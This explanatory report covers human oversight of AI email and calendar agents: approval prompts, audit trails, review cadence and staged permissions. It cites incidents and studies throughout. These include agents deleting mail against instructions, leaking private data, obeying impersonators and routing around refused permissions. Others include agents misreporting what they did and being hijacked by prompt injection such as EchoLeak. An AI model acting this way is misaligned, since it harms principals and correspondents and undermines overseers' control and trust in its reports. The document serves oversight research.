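# Human oversight of AI agents that handle email and calendars: approvals, audit trails, scheduled review and staged permissions

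## What is an email and calendar agent, and who is supposed to control it?

An email and calendar agent is an AI system that reads a person's messages and appointments and acts on them through software tools. It drafts, sends, files and deletes mail, and it creates, moves and cancels meetings. *Agent* here means any AI system that carries out such actions, unlike a chatbot, which only returns text. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents often work while the principal is doing something else, so the principal mostly cannot supervise them by watching, as people ordinarily do with tools. People rely instead on approvals before an action, a record of what happened, scheduled review of that record, and permissions that start narrow and widen as the agent proves reliable.

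### How the agent works

An email and calendar agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so surrounding software gives it access through a *connector*, a link to a service such as Gmail or Outlook that the user or an administrator has authorised. The connector offers tools, which are named operations such as searching messages, reading a thread, creating a draft, sending, deleting, finding a free slot and inviting people.

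The agent works in a loop. The software sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, such as a search for recent messages from a client. The software runs the search, adds the results to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

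At each step, the model only outputs a request, which other software carries out. A check between the model and that software applies regardless of what the model writes. For example, if the software withholds the send tool, the model cannot send mail. A written instruction such as "never send without asking" is weaker, because the model may misinterpret it or lose track of it.

The loop is also vulnerable because everything reaches the model as text, including both the principal's request and strangers' emails. This makes *prompt injection* possible, where the agent mistakes text in a message, invitation or file for an instruction from its principal. Microsoft's agent, Scout, tags emails, web pages and Teams messages as external content so that the model treats them as data. Microsoft gives no figure for how often this works in its documentation of the safeguard.

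### From drafting to running in the background

Products differ widely in what starts the loop and how far it runs. A drafting assistant starts when the user asks for a reply and stops once it has written a draft, which the user decides whether to send.

Other agents act, but only when asked. ChatGPT has been one of these since March 2026, when OpenAI let it send mail through Outlook and schedule meetings in Outlook and Google calendars. Before then, it could only read and summarise content from connected apps (AI Productivity, 2026). Anthropic's Claude gained similar abilities in Microsoft 365 on 7 July, including drafting, sending and organising email, managing calendar events and changing mailbox settings (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). In both cases the write tools stay off until an administrator turns them on.

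The newest products start work without a new request from the user. Their makers call them "always-on", though a timer often starts them. Scout has a background mode called heartbeat that repeats one prompt (such as "triage my inbox") during set working hours, at an interval the user picks, from every 15 minutes to every two hours. According to Microsoft, it can also run a task when a condition is met. Anthropic's Duet checks the user's accounts every few hours, which Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* accurately describes as periodic review, not continuous monitoring. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can respond to events in Gmail, and a trigger of that kind lets an outsider start a run by sending an email.

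### The products in late 2026

Microsoft (2026) announced Scout on 2 June as an experimental release for organisations in its Frontier preview programme. Scout schedules meetings across time zones, blocks out working time, and reads and sends mail. Before it sends an email or posts in Teams, it shows an *approval prompt*, a request that a person must accept or reject before the action happens. For email, the prompt includes a preview of the content. The user can approve once, deny, or choose "Always allow", which adds that pattern of action to a list of those Scout can take without approval. Background runs have a separate, stricter permission policy.

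Microsoft's documentation also states that Scout takes no sensitive action without the user's explicit consent. That is true only if consent can be given well in advance, because a user who chooses "Always allow" in June also approves any action that matches the pattern in December. The documentation also describes optional modes that skip step-by-step approval. Microsoft recommends them only for low-risk work, and administrators can switch them off.

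Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, for individual subscribers in the United States. Duet sends a morning briefing, drafts next steps and "waits for your ok when it matters", according to the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*. Press reports say that Duet shows the proposed action and waits for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something. It may not trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user agrees. Other actions go to an *automated reviewer*, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* identifies it as the classifier Anthropic already uses in its other Claude products. So the first check on much of what Duet does in a mailbox is another AI system. Anthropic warns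 that Duet can misjudge urgency, as CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* noted.

OpenAI's counterpart is a personal agent called a dot, which the company launched on 29 September with *Introducing dots*. A dot starts with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask. Users can add Custom Rules that set which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot found that a tester had forgotten to bill for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved.

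A dot has a tighter limit when it acts entirely unprompted, which OpenAI calls proactive research. It can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* adds that neither Custom Rules nor the dot itself can lift this limit. Jobs the user has scheduled follow different rules.

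Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark compete with these. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) describes running Muse, Dots and Duet side by side on his own inbox. He also occasionally tries Spark, which Google had just renamed "Tasks". Muse, Dots and Duet summarise his mail each morning and draft replies, which he always rejects, partly because he wants to know what goes out in his name. This is one user's experience, and it does not establish which actions Muse or Tasks would take without asking.

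### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can work inside the user's own account, with access to everything the user can reach. Its messages carry the user's name and address, so the recipient sees nothing unusual. In the sample conversation on Anthropic's product page, Duet drafts an email to an investor and asks, "Send from you?" Unless the agent's software keeps a separate record, there may be only a mail system log showing that the user sent a message.

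The alternative is to give the agent its own account. Colleagues can then see when the agent is writing, and an administrator can cut it off without locking out the employee. OpenAI's Dots agents may move partly in this direction. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported in December that OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses, so that a user can copy a dot into a thread.

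Microsoft's descriptions of Scout differ on whose identity the agent uses. According to the launch post, each agent operates "under its own governed Entra identity" (Entra is Microsoft's directory of who may sign in to what). According to the preview documentation, Scout signs in with the user's existing credentials and has the permissions of the user's account. Perhaps the post describes the planned product and the documentation describes the version people can install now. An organisation that wants to be able to tell afterwards whether a person or an agent sent a message would need to find out which identity Scout uses before switching it on.

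Mixed arrangements also exist. In *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport*, Heil (2026) describes agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Some have their own Microsoft 365 account, a directory profile and a place in the organisation chart. An agent may have its own identity, act with the authority of the user it works for, or hold a full user account, and Heil warns that governance differs between these arrangements. A separate identity matters most when something looks wrong. In November Microsoft (2026) announced controls that restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps their own access, which is possible only if the system can tell the two apart. By then organisations had registered more than 50 million agents of all kinds in Agent 365, Microsoft's management service.

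### The people with a stake

The user gives the agent its tasks and answers its prompts. The administrator decides whether the agent runs and what it can connect to. For example, before anyone can use Claude's write tools in Microsoft 365, an Entra administrator has to consent to the wider permissions and an admin has to enable the tools for the organisation. In larger firms, several people share the administrator's role. Heil divides the work among five leads, and points out that the security analysts who see an alert are not the IT staff who know the agent.

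The employer is usually a principal as well, since it owns the mailbox and the client relationship, and its wishes can differ from the user's. How much control it has depends partly on default settings, which can change quickly. At the end of September, dots were off by default on ChatGPT Enterprise. They were on by default by 2 December, when OpenAI published *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. After that change, an employer had to act to keep them out. Duet's preview excludes Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. If an employee manages to connect a work mailbox to a personal Duet subscription, the employer has only the controls on its own mail system.

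An agent also affects the people its user corresponds with, who never agreed to deal with it. A website can block an agent, as a large online retailer did with Muse soon after Muse launched, citing privacy and security risks. Someone who receives an agent's email from a colleague's usual address doesn't have that choice, and often can't tell that an agent was involved.

These people are also affected when an agent leaves their messages unanswered. Siegler at first checked his inbox alongside the agents, then stopped, and he now jokes that anyone still waiting for an answer should blame the agent. Approval prompts do not catch messages that an agent wrongly skips, because a prompt appears only when the agent proposes an action.

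### Before, during and after an action

People can step in before an agent acts, while it is working and afterwards. Before an action, they can limit the agent's permissions, write rules and answer approval prompts. During a task, they can watch and interrupt. Scout has pause and cancel controls, and Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported that a user can open a dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing. But Scout queues typed messages and processes them in order, so it may not process a typed "stop" right away. A single email is also sent too quickly for anyone to interrupt it.

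After the agent acts, people rely on the *audit trail*, the stored record of what the agent did, on whose authority, with what inputs, and with whose approval. How much they can repair depends on the action.

| Action | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Discard the draft | Nothing |
| Archive or label a message | Move it back | Any deadline that passed in the meantime |
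| Delete a message | Restore it from the trash, until the service empties the trash | After that, the loss |
| Block out the user's own time | Remove the entry | Perhaps a colleague who saw the slot as busy and booked another |
| Invite people to a meeting, or move it | Cancel it or move it back | The notices, and whatever the invitees rearranged |
| Send an email outside the organisation | No reliable way | The text, in someone else's mailbox |

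Some mail services hold a message for a few seconds before sending it, and some can recall mail sent between colleagues. Neither feature helps once the message has reached another organisation's server. This is the main reason makers require approval for sending but not for reading or drafting. Changes to mailbox settings can also have effects that can't be undone, though this is less obvious. The user can quickly switch off a mistaken automatic reply, but everyone who wrote in the meantime has already received it.

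### One rescheduled meeting

Suppose an account manager tells her agent to move Thursday's client meeting to next week. The agent lists Thursday's events, finds a meeting with five attendees, reads the recent thread with the client, compares calendars and picks Tuesday at ten. So far it has only read information, so there is nothing to undo.

It then drafts a note to the client, and an approval prompt shows her the recipients and the wording. She can catch a wrong name or a curt tone, but the preview doesn't show that she has two meetings with this client on Thursday and the agent chose the wrong one, or that ten o'clock is in her time zone and the client is an hour behind. To catch those mistakes, she would have to open the calendar and redo part of the work she delegated. If prompts come often enough, she may stop reading them, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

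She approves, and the note goes out. The agent then has to move the calendar entry, which sends a notice to all five attendees. A second prompt appears only if the product treats a calendar notice like a message. Microsoft's open-ended list of sensitive actions includes emails and Teams posts but doesn't mention invitations. If she notices the time-zone mistake now and cancels, the task is left half done, with a note about Tuesday already sent to the client and the calendar still showing Thursday.

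If the agent had been running in the background, the prompt would have waited until she came out of another meeting, while the client went on preparing for Thursday. Or, if she had chosen "Always allow" some weeks earlier, the agent might have sent the note without asking her.

That evening she reads the audit trail and finds that the agent declined an internal budget meeting to free Tuesday at ten. She had never allowed that, so it is an *out-of-authorization action*, meaning any action beyond what the principal allowed, whether or not it causes harm. She can accept the budget meeting again, although its organiser has already seen her decline. The most she can do for the client is send a correction. How much the correction helps depends on her *review cadence*, which is how often, and on what triggers, a person examines the audit trail. If she looks every evening, the client learns the right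 time well before the meeting, but if she looks only once a month, the client may well have joined the call at the wrong hour before she finds the mistake.

If the next twenty reschedulings go well and she chooses "Always allow" for notes to this client, she moves the agent up a *capability tier*, a defined set of actions it may take with a defined degree of human involvement. Moving an agent up a tier is a *promotion*, and moving it down is a *demotion*. *Staged trust* means promoting an agent as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Her twenty good cases are some evidence, but Scout's prompt offers "Always allow" even on the first message.

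## What goes wrong when an agent handles mail and meetings?

In the rescheduling example, the account manager could catch the wrong time before she approved the note, but she could find the declined budget meeting only in the audit trail. The principal learns of other failures only when a recipient complains. The cause of a failure largely determines who can catch it, and when.

The evidence comes from users' public accounts of incidents, a benchmark, a large collection of complaints, and a laboratory study in which researchers tried to make agents fail. None of these measures how often agents fail in ordinary offices.

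### An instruction that disappears

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to accounts such as email. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. She then used it on her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

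The agent started clearing the inbox anyway. Yue repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan.

Yue blamed *compaction*, in which the software replaces older text with a shorter summary when a session reaches the limit of what the model can take in. Every email the agent reads counts toward that limit. Yue's instruction came before the emails, so it was among the older text. If the summary left it out, the model continued the cleanup without any instruction to wait. By her account, the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which suggests that the toy inbox never did. In that case, weeks of good behaviour on the toy inbox could not have revealed the fault.

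Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on her own posts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed something. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just restated the rule, so the reply doesn't show that the model still had the rule while it was deleting emails.

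The agent also reported that it had saved the rule to its memory file and that this would not happen again. A saved rule may survive the next compaction, but it is still text that the model has to interpret.

Before the agent acted, Yue's only protection was a sentence in the conversation. Software that held each deletion until she clicked a button would have stopped the first one, whatever the summary left out. Her stop messages were similarly weak because they were also text for the agent to process. Killing the processes shut down the software that ran the agent. She could still find the damage afterwards in her trash and archive folders. Her correspondents were unlikely to alert her, because they would see only that she hadn't replied.

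### The wrong audience

A personal AI agent posted the private finances of Shane Mac, chief executive of the startup XMTP Labs, in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Mac had used the agent since August without trouble before an employee sent him a screenshot of the message. The message showed his bank balances, the construction costs of a house project, and recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reported that it went out under Mac's name and that other executives could read it for about two hours.

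Mac ran two agents on Grok Bot, a service from SpaceXAI. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts but not move money, and "Chief of Staff" was linked to the company's Slack. He thought using separate agents kept his personal and work affairs apart. But Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that the two agents shared one cloud computer, and according to Heute they could communicate with each other.

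Accounts of what happened next differ. Heute reports that the Slack agent received a financial summary from something called "CFO" and posted it in the executive channel. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names. Mac first wrote that nobody had prompted the post, and later that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". He had asked for a monthly summary of his finances, so the instruction may have been unclear about where to send it.

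Each agent's permissions looked sensible separately. Read-only access to a bank account prevents payments, but it doesn't stop the information from leaking through a second agent that can post messages, so anyone setting permissions has to consider what connected agents can do together. A prompt showing the destination channel would have given Mac a chance to stop the post, though he might have overlooked the mistake if the channel names were similar. After the incident he disconnected all his personal accounts from the agents.

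Ordinary scheduling produces milder versions of the same mistake. Mint also describes a parent who had Meta's Muse organise a birthday party. Two of the invited children had the same first name, and Muse merged them into one guest. It also looked for clear yes or no answers and failed to count replies such as "Oh great, see you there." The parent caught the merged entry because she checked the list and knew there were two children.

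Another user's agent, made by the startup Instinct, booked a restaurant for an evening when she already had plans, even though it had information about those plans. She had the agent cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive its no-show fee of $50 a head, and the restaurant agreed. In both cases the user already knew the fact that exposed the mistake, but an assistant, or a manager reviewing the record a week later, might not have known it.

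### Going beyond the instruction

An agent can also go beyond an instruction that is clear and still in its context. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built the benchmark AuthorizationBench to measure this. They started with 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. For each, they recorded what the user asked for, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions fell outside the request. They expanded the cases into 286 tasks across ten settings, including 38 office tasks.

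Each task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. For example, a similar item may sit beside the ones the user asked about, or an unauthorised shortcut may take fewer steps than the permitted route. Sometimes a person with no authority presents an extra action as reasonable. No technical barrier stops the agent from overstepping, but it can always finish the task without doing so. A simulated user answers the agent's questions.

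The researchers ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, on three *harnesses* (the software that runs an agent's loop), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents took an action they weren't authorized to take in 19.2% of runs. At high effort on OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of any configuration (10.5%) and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had the highest (26.6%).

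Routine requests should produce fewer failures than these rates suggest, because the benchmark's tasks are designed to tempt the agent to overstep. However, the benchmark counts only the oversteps that its authors listed in advance, so it misses any others. Its runs last about five minutes, which is too short to show what might go wrong when an agent works in a mailbox for weeks.

More reasoning did not help overall. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Two of the models changed in opposite directions, with GPT-5.6 Sol improving from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 worsening from 16.2% to 19.6%. Users therefore can't assume that turning up the reasoning setting will make an agent stay within its instructions more often.

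Checking whether the agent finished the job doesn't help much to detect unauthorized actions either. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorized action, almost exactly the overall rate. Agents also did not overstep significantly less often when the extra action would cause direct harm (17.9%) than when it would not (20.8%).

Zhang and colleagues also repeated 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of failure, the figure would be about 47%. The 30 tasks may have been somewhat easier than the rest, but the gap suggests that failures cluster in particular tasks. A user who rarely gives the agent those tasks could see a long record without failures and learn little about how it handles them.

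Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The link may not be causal, and the researchers call for studies with real people before anyone treats it as such. In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked its first question only after the first overstep. An email agent that did this might delete one batch of messages and then ask whether to delete the next.

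### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work, and identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Many of the posts came from programmers, so the results are only indirect evidence about email.

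In 498 of the reported failures, the agent acted outside the scope of its task. In another 276, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. That is more than three times the 81 complaints that an agent had asked when it should have gone ahead.

That ratio is weak evidence that agents ask too rarely, because people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no relation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of these users had experienced it. Survey participants rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they were judging single scenarios, while approval fatigue builds over many prompts.

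Across the survey's 23 categories of failure, the more serious participants considered a failure, the less noticeable they expected it to be (a rank correlation of −0.61). Taking a consequential step without asking was among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and many had never experienced the failures they were rating. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on users to spot the worst mistakes.

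### Actions that no approval step covers

Some failures happen because the approval step doesn't cover the action the agent takes. The Instinct user in Mint's report had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to suggest alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She never approved it, but the shop emailed to confirm the purchase. As she understood it, the approval link applied only to credit cards and the agent had paid with store credit, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have prevented the purchase.

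Agents can also send messages without approval. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* described a case from March 2026 in which a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. A Meta spokesperson responded that no user data had been mishandled and that the agent had only answered a question. But when an agent handles correspondence, sending an answer is a consequential action because people act on it.

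In other cases, nobody has set the agent a limit. AI Digest runs AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals over days or weeks. In late 2025 the agents sent unsolicited emails to charities and games journalists, and AI Digest acknowledged in its own account that most of these contained errors or invented claims. On Christmas Day one of the agents sent the programmer Rob Pike an unrequested message thanking him for his work, and he complained publicly. Requiring a person to approve each new recipient would have given that person a chance to stop these emails. Instead, recipients who had never agreed to take part had to object themselves.

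### Taking orders from the wrong person

Agents deal with many people besides their principal and don't always distinguish between them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with six OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, chat access and broad control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The study was designed to show that certain failures were possible, so it gives no failure rates. The agents also had no restrictions on which tools they could use, unlike the commercial products with approval prompts.

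In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash for a list of recent emails, claiming to be short of time. He was not Ash's principal, but Ash gave him 124 records showing senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash also gave him the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

A second agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent provided it unredacted, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The researchers had invented the data. A third agent declined to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its principal, but revealed the principal's private email address.

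One researcher impersonated Ash's principal by changing his display name in a chat to match the principal's. In the original channel, Ash noticed that the account ID was different and refused his instructions, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its own files. Another researcher later used the same trick to have Ash email all its contacts a fabricated and defamatory warning about a named man. Within minutes, several recipients had asked the researcher about the message, raising the alarm before the principal did.

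The study also shows how a confirmation step can fail when the agent asks the wrong person. A researcher emailed Ash a made-up password and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its entire local mail setup. She agreed, and agreed again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped the setup and lost access to its mail. She had no authority to approve the reset, because the mail setup belonged to Ash's principal. He would have had a chance to refuse if the approval prompt had gone to his account instead of appearing in the conversation with her.

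Agents can run up costs without taking any single action that looks alarming. In another test, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill model use). One agent also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. If two automatic email assistants got into a similar exchange, each message might look harmless, so a person would probably notice only from the volume of mail or the bill.

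### Instructions planted in emails and invitations

Anyone who knows the user's address can attempt prompt injection by sending an email or calendar invitation, without holding a conversation with the agent. Some calendar services display an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an agent summarising tomorrow's meetings may read a stranger's description of an event the user has never opened.

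The damage depends on what else the agent can do. If it can only read and summarise, planted text might produce a misleading summary. If it can also send messages or open web links, the text might cause it to pass private information to the attacker.

In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor described an early version of this, in which an employee could plant text in a public Slack channel to influence Slack's AI assistant when a colleague used it. The demonstrations required the colleague to click a link. Slack patched a flaw the next day but did not confirm that it was the same one, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

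A 2025 flaw called EchoLeak was more serious because the attacker needed neither a colleague's account nor a click from the user. The security firm Aim Security found that an email from outside an organisation could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a user's mail and files, leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

Current models often refuse obvious attempts to manipulate them. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent rejected instructions that a researcher had hidden in encoded text, placed in an image or disguised as system commands. But a more gradual approach worked on the agent Ash. A researcher persuaded it to help write rules for the chat server and to save a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document, and his later changes led Ash to remove people from the server and send emails that its principal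 had not authorised.

AuthorizationBench, a recent study by Zhang and colleagues, compared 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent met malicious text in one task and an ordinary pressure in the other. The malicious text either commanded a forbidden action or included a forged approval or policy. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures. With malicious text, the rate ranged from 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 24.9% for GLM 5.3.

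The result shows that blocking outsiders' instructions would leave many failures in place, since agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. It doesn't show that ordinary pressure is the greater danger. The benchmark matched the pairs on whether the forbidden action caused direct harm, while a real attacker would pick a damaging action and could keep sending messages until one worked. The tasks were also not specific to email, and the tests left out the outer defences that products may add.

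An approval prompt can expose a hijacked email if the user notices an unfamiliar recipient or an odd attachment. It doesn't help if data leaves through a route that needs no approval, such as opening a link. The audit trail can reveal the cause afterwards only if it includes the text the agent read. The recipient is unlikely to complain, because the data went to the attacker.

### When the agent's own report is wrong

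Many users learn what an agent did from the agent itself, and its reports can be false. After wiping its mail setup, Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its principal logged in to the mail provider's website and found the email still there. Another agent in the same study listed six emails when a researcher asked for everything from the previous twelve hours, then eighteen when he asked it to check again.

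In the Reddit posts, Mittal and colleagues counted 679 complaints that an agent had misreported its own actions, more than the 498 about exceeding the scope of a task. An approval prompt can't catch a false report, because the report comes after the action. Someone can catch it by checking the mail server's log or the sent folder instead of relying on the agent's summary.

| What went wrong | Could a person catch it before the action? | In the record afterwards? | Through a recipient? |
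|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lost an instruction (Yue) | Yes, if software holds each deletion for approval | Yes, in the trash and archive folders | Unlikely, since senders simply get no answer |
| The agent chose the wrong audience (Mac) | Yes, if a prompt shows the destination and the user reads it carefully | Yes, but others may already have read the message | Yes, an employee told Mac |
| The agent went beyond a clear instruction (AuthorizationBench) | Only if the extra action triggers a prompt | Yes, if the reviewer compares the record with the instruction | Only if the extra action affects someone else |
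| The approval step did not cover the action (store credit) | No | Yes | Sometimes; the shop confirmed the purchase by email |
| Nobody had limited whom the agent could contact (AI Village) | Yes, with approval for each new recipient | Yes, in the sent folder | Yes, Pike complained |
| The agent obeyed someone other than its principal (*Agents of Chaos*) | Yes, if the prompt goes to the principal's own account | Yes, if the record shows who made the request | Yes for the defamatory email, but not for the leaked emails |
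| The agent followed planted text (EchoLeak) | Sometimes, but not if data leaves without a prompt | Only if the record includes what the agent read | Unlikely, since the attacker receives the data |
| The agent misreported what it had done (Ash's "deleted" secret) | No, the report comes after the action | Yes, in the mail service's own records | Sometimes, if someone asks about a message that never arrived |

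## Does asking for approval before each action keep a person in control?

An approval prompt could have stopped Yue's deletions and Mac's leaked bank balances if someone had read it and said no. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often people do this. They suggest that a person who must approve every action keeps the power to stop the agent but often doesn't use it.

### A written rule and an enforced gate

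A written instruction to ask first, like Yue's, works only if the model follows it, so a dependable approval prompt needs a check in the software around the model. When the model requests the send tool, the software compares the request with a list of actions that need approval, holds it, and displays it with buttons to accept or refuse. The software sends the message only if the user accepts, and if she refuses, the model receives the refusal as text. The model may still bypass this check if it can send email another way, such as through a web browser signed in to the same mailbox.

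AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends using fixed rules rather than a language model to decide which requests to hold for approval. A model that has read the same malicious email as the agent might rate a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS also advises that a request nobody answers in time should normally stay blocked.

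A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how programmers handle permission requests, describes an interviewee who refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits he had set. Similarly, if a user refused to let an email agent attach a contract, the agent might paste the terms into the message instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

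### How often people say no

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% does not prove carelessness, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful reader would approve 99% of them. The rejected plans show that users read some of what the agent gives them. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is a poor measure of whether they would spot a dangerous one.

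To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

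The reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early in a session.

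Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

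This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make that mode look worse. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode and don't show how often an ordinary session goes wrong.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen the reviewer across its products, but that the data were specific to Claude Code.

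### Why people approve what they should block

People who supervise automated systems often check them too little, which psychologists call *complacency*. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task when the dangerous prompt appeared. Someone whose email agent interrupts her during a meeting is in a similar position.

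*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research finding that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. This is a problem for approval prompts, because as an agent improves, its user sees fewer bad requests and has less reason to read the next request.

Even attentive people may accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong.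 For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An approval prompt also presents an answer, often before the user has thought about what it should be.

Many programmers say they no longer read every approval request. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

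More encouragingly, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. The true figures are probably lower, since people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

### Would people read their own email more carefully?

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to email. Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. Its testers were writing code in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. Dangerous commands can also be hard to recognise, whereas most people can judge a plainly written email sent in their own name.

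Some evidence from medicine supports this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. When hospitals tried these drafts in live use, clinicians used few of them and edited nearly all of those before sending. They were clearly reading the text, but they might still miss a wrong fact or recipient. Clinicians also have professional duties that most office workers lack.

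People can also be inattentive when the stakes are high. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review of research on trust, reports that complacency and automation bias tend to increase when workload is high and the consequences are serious.

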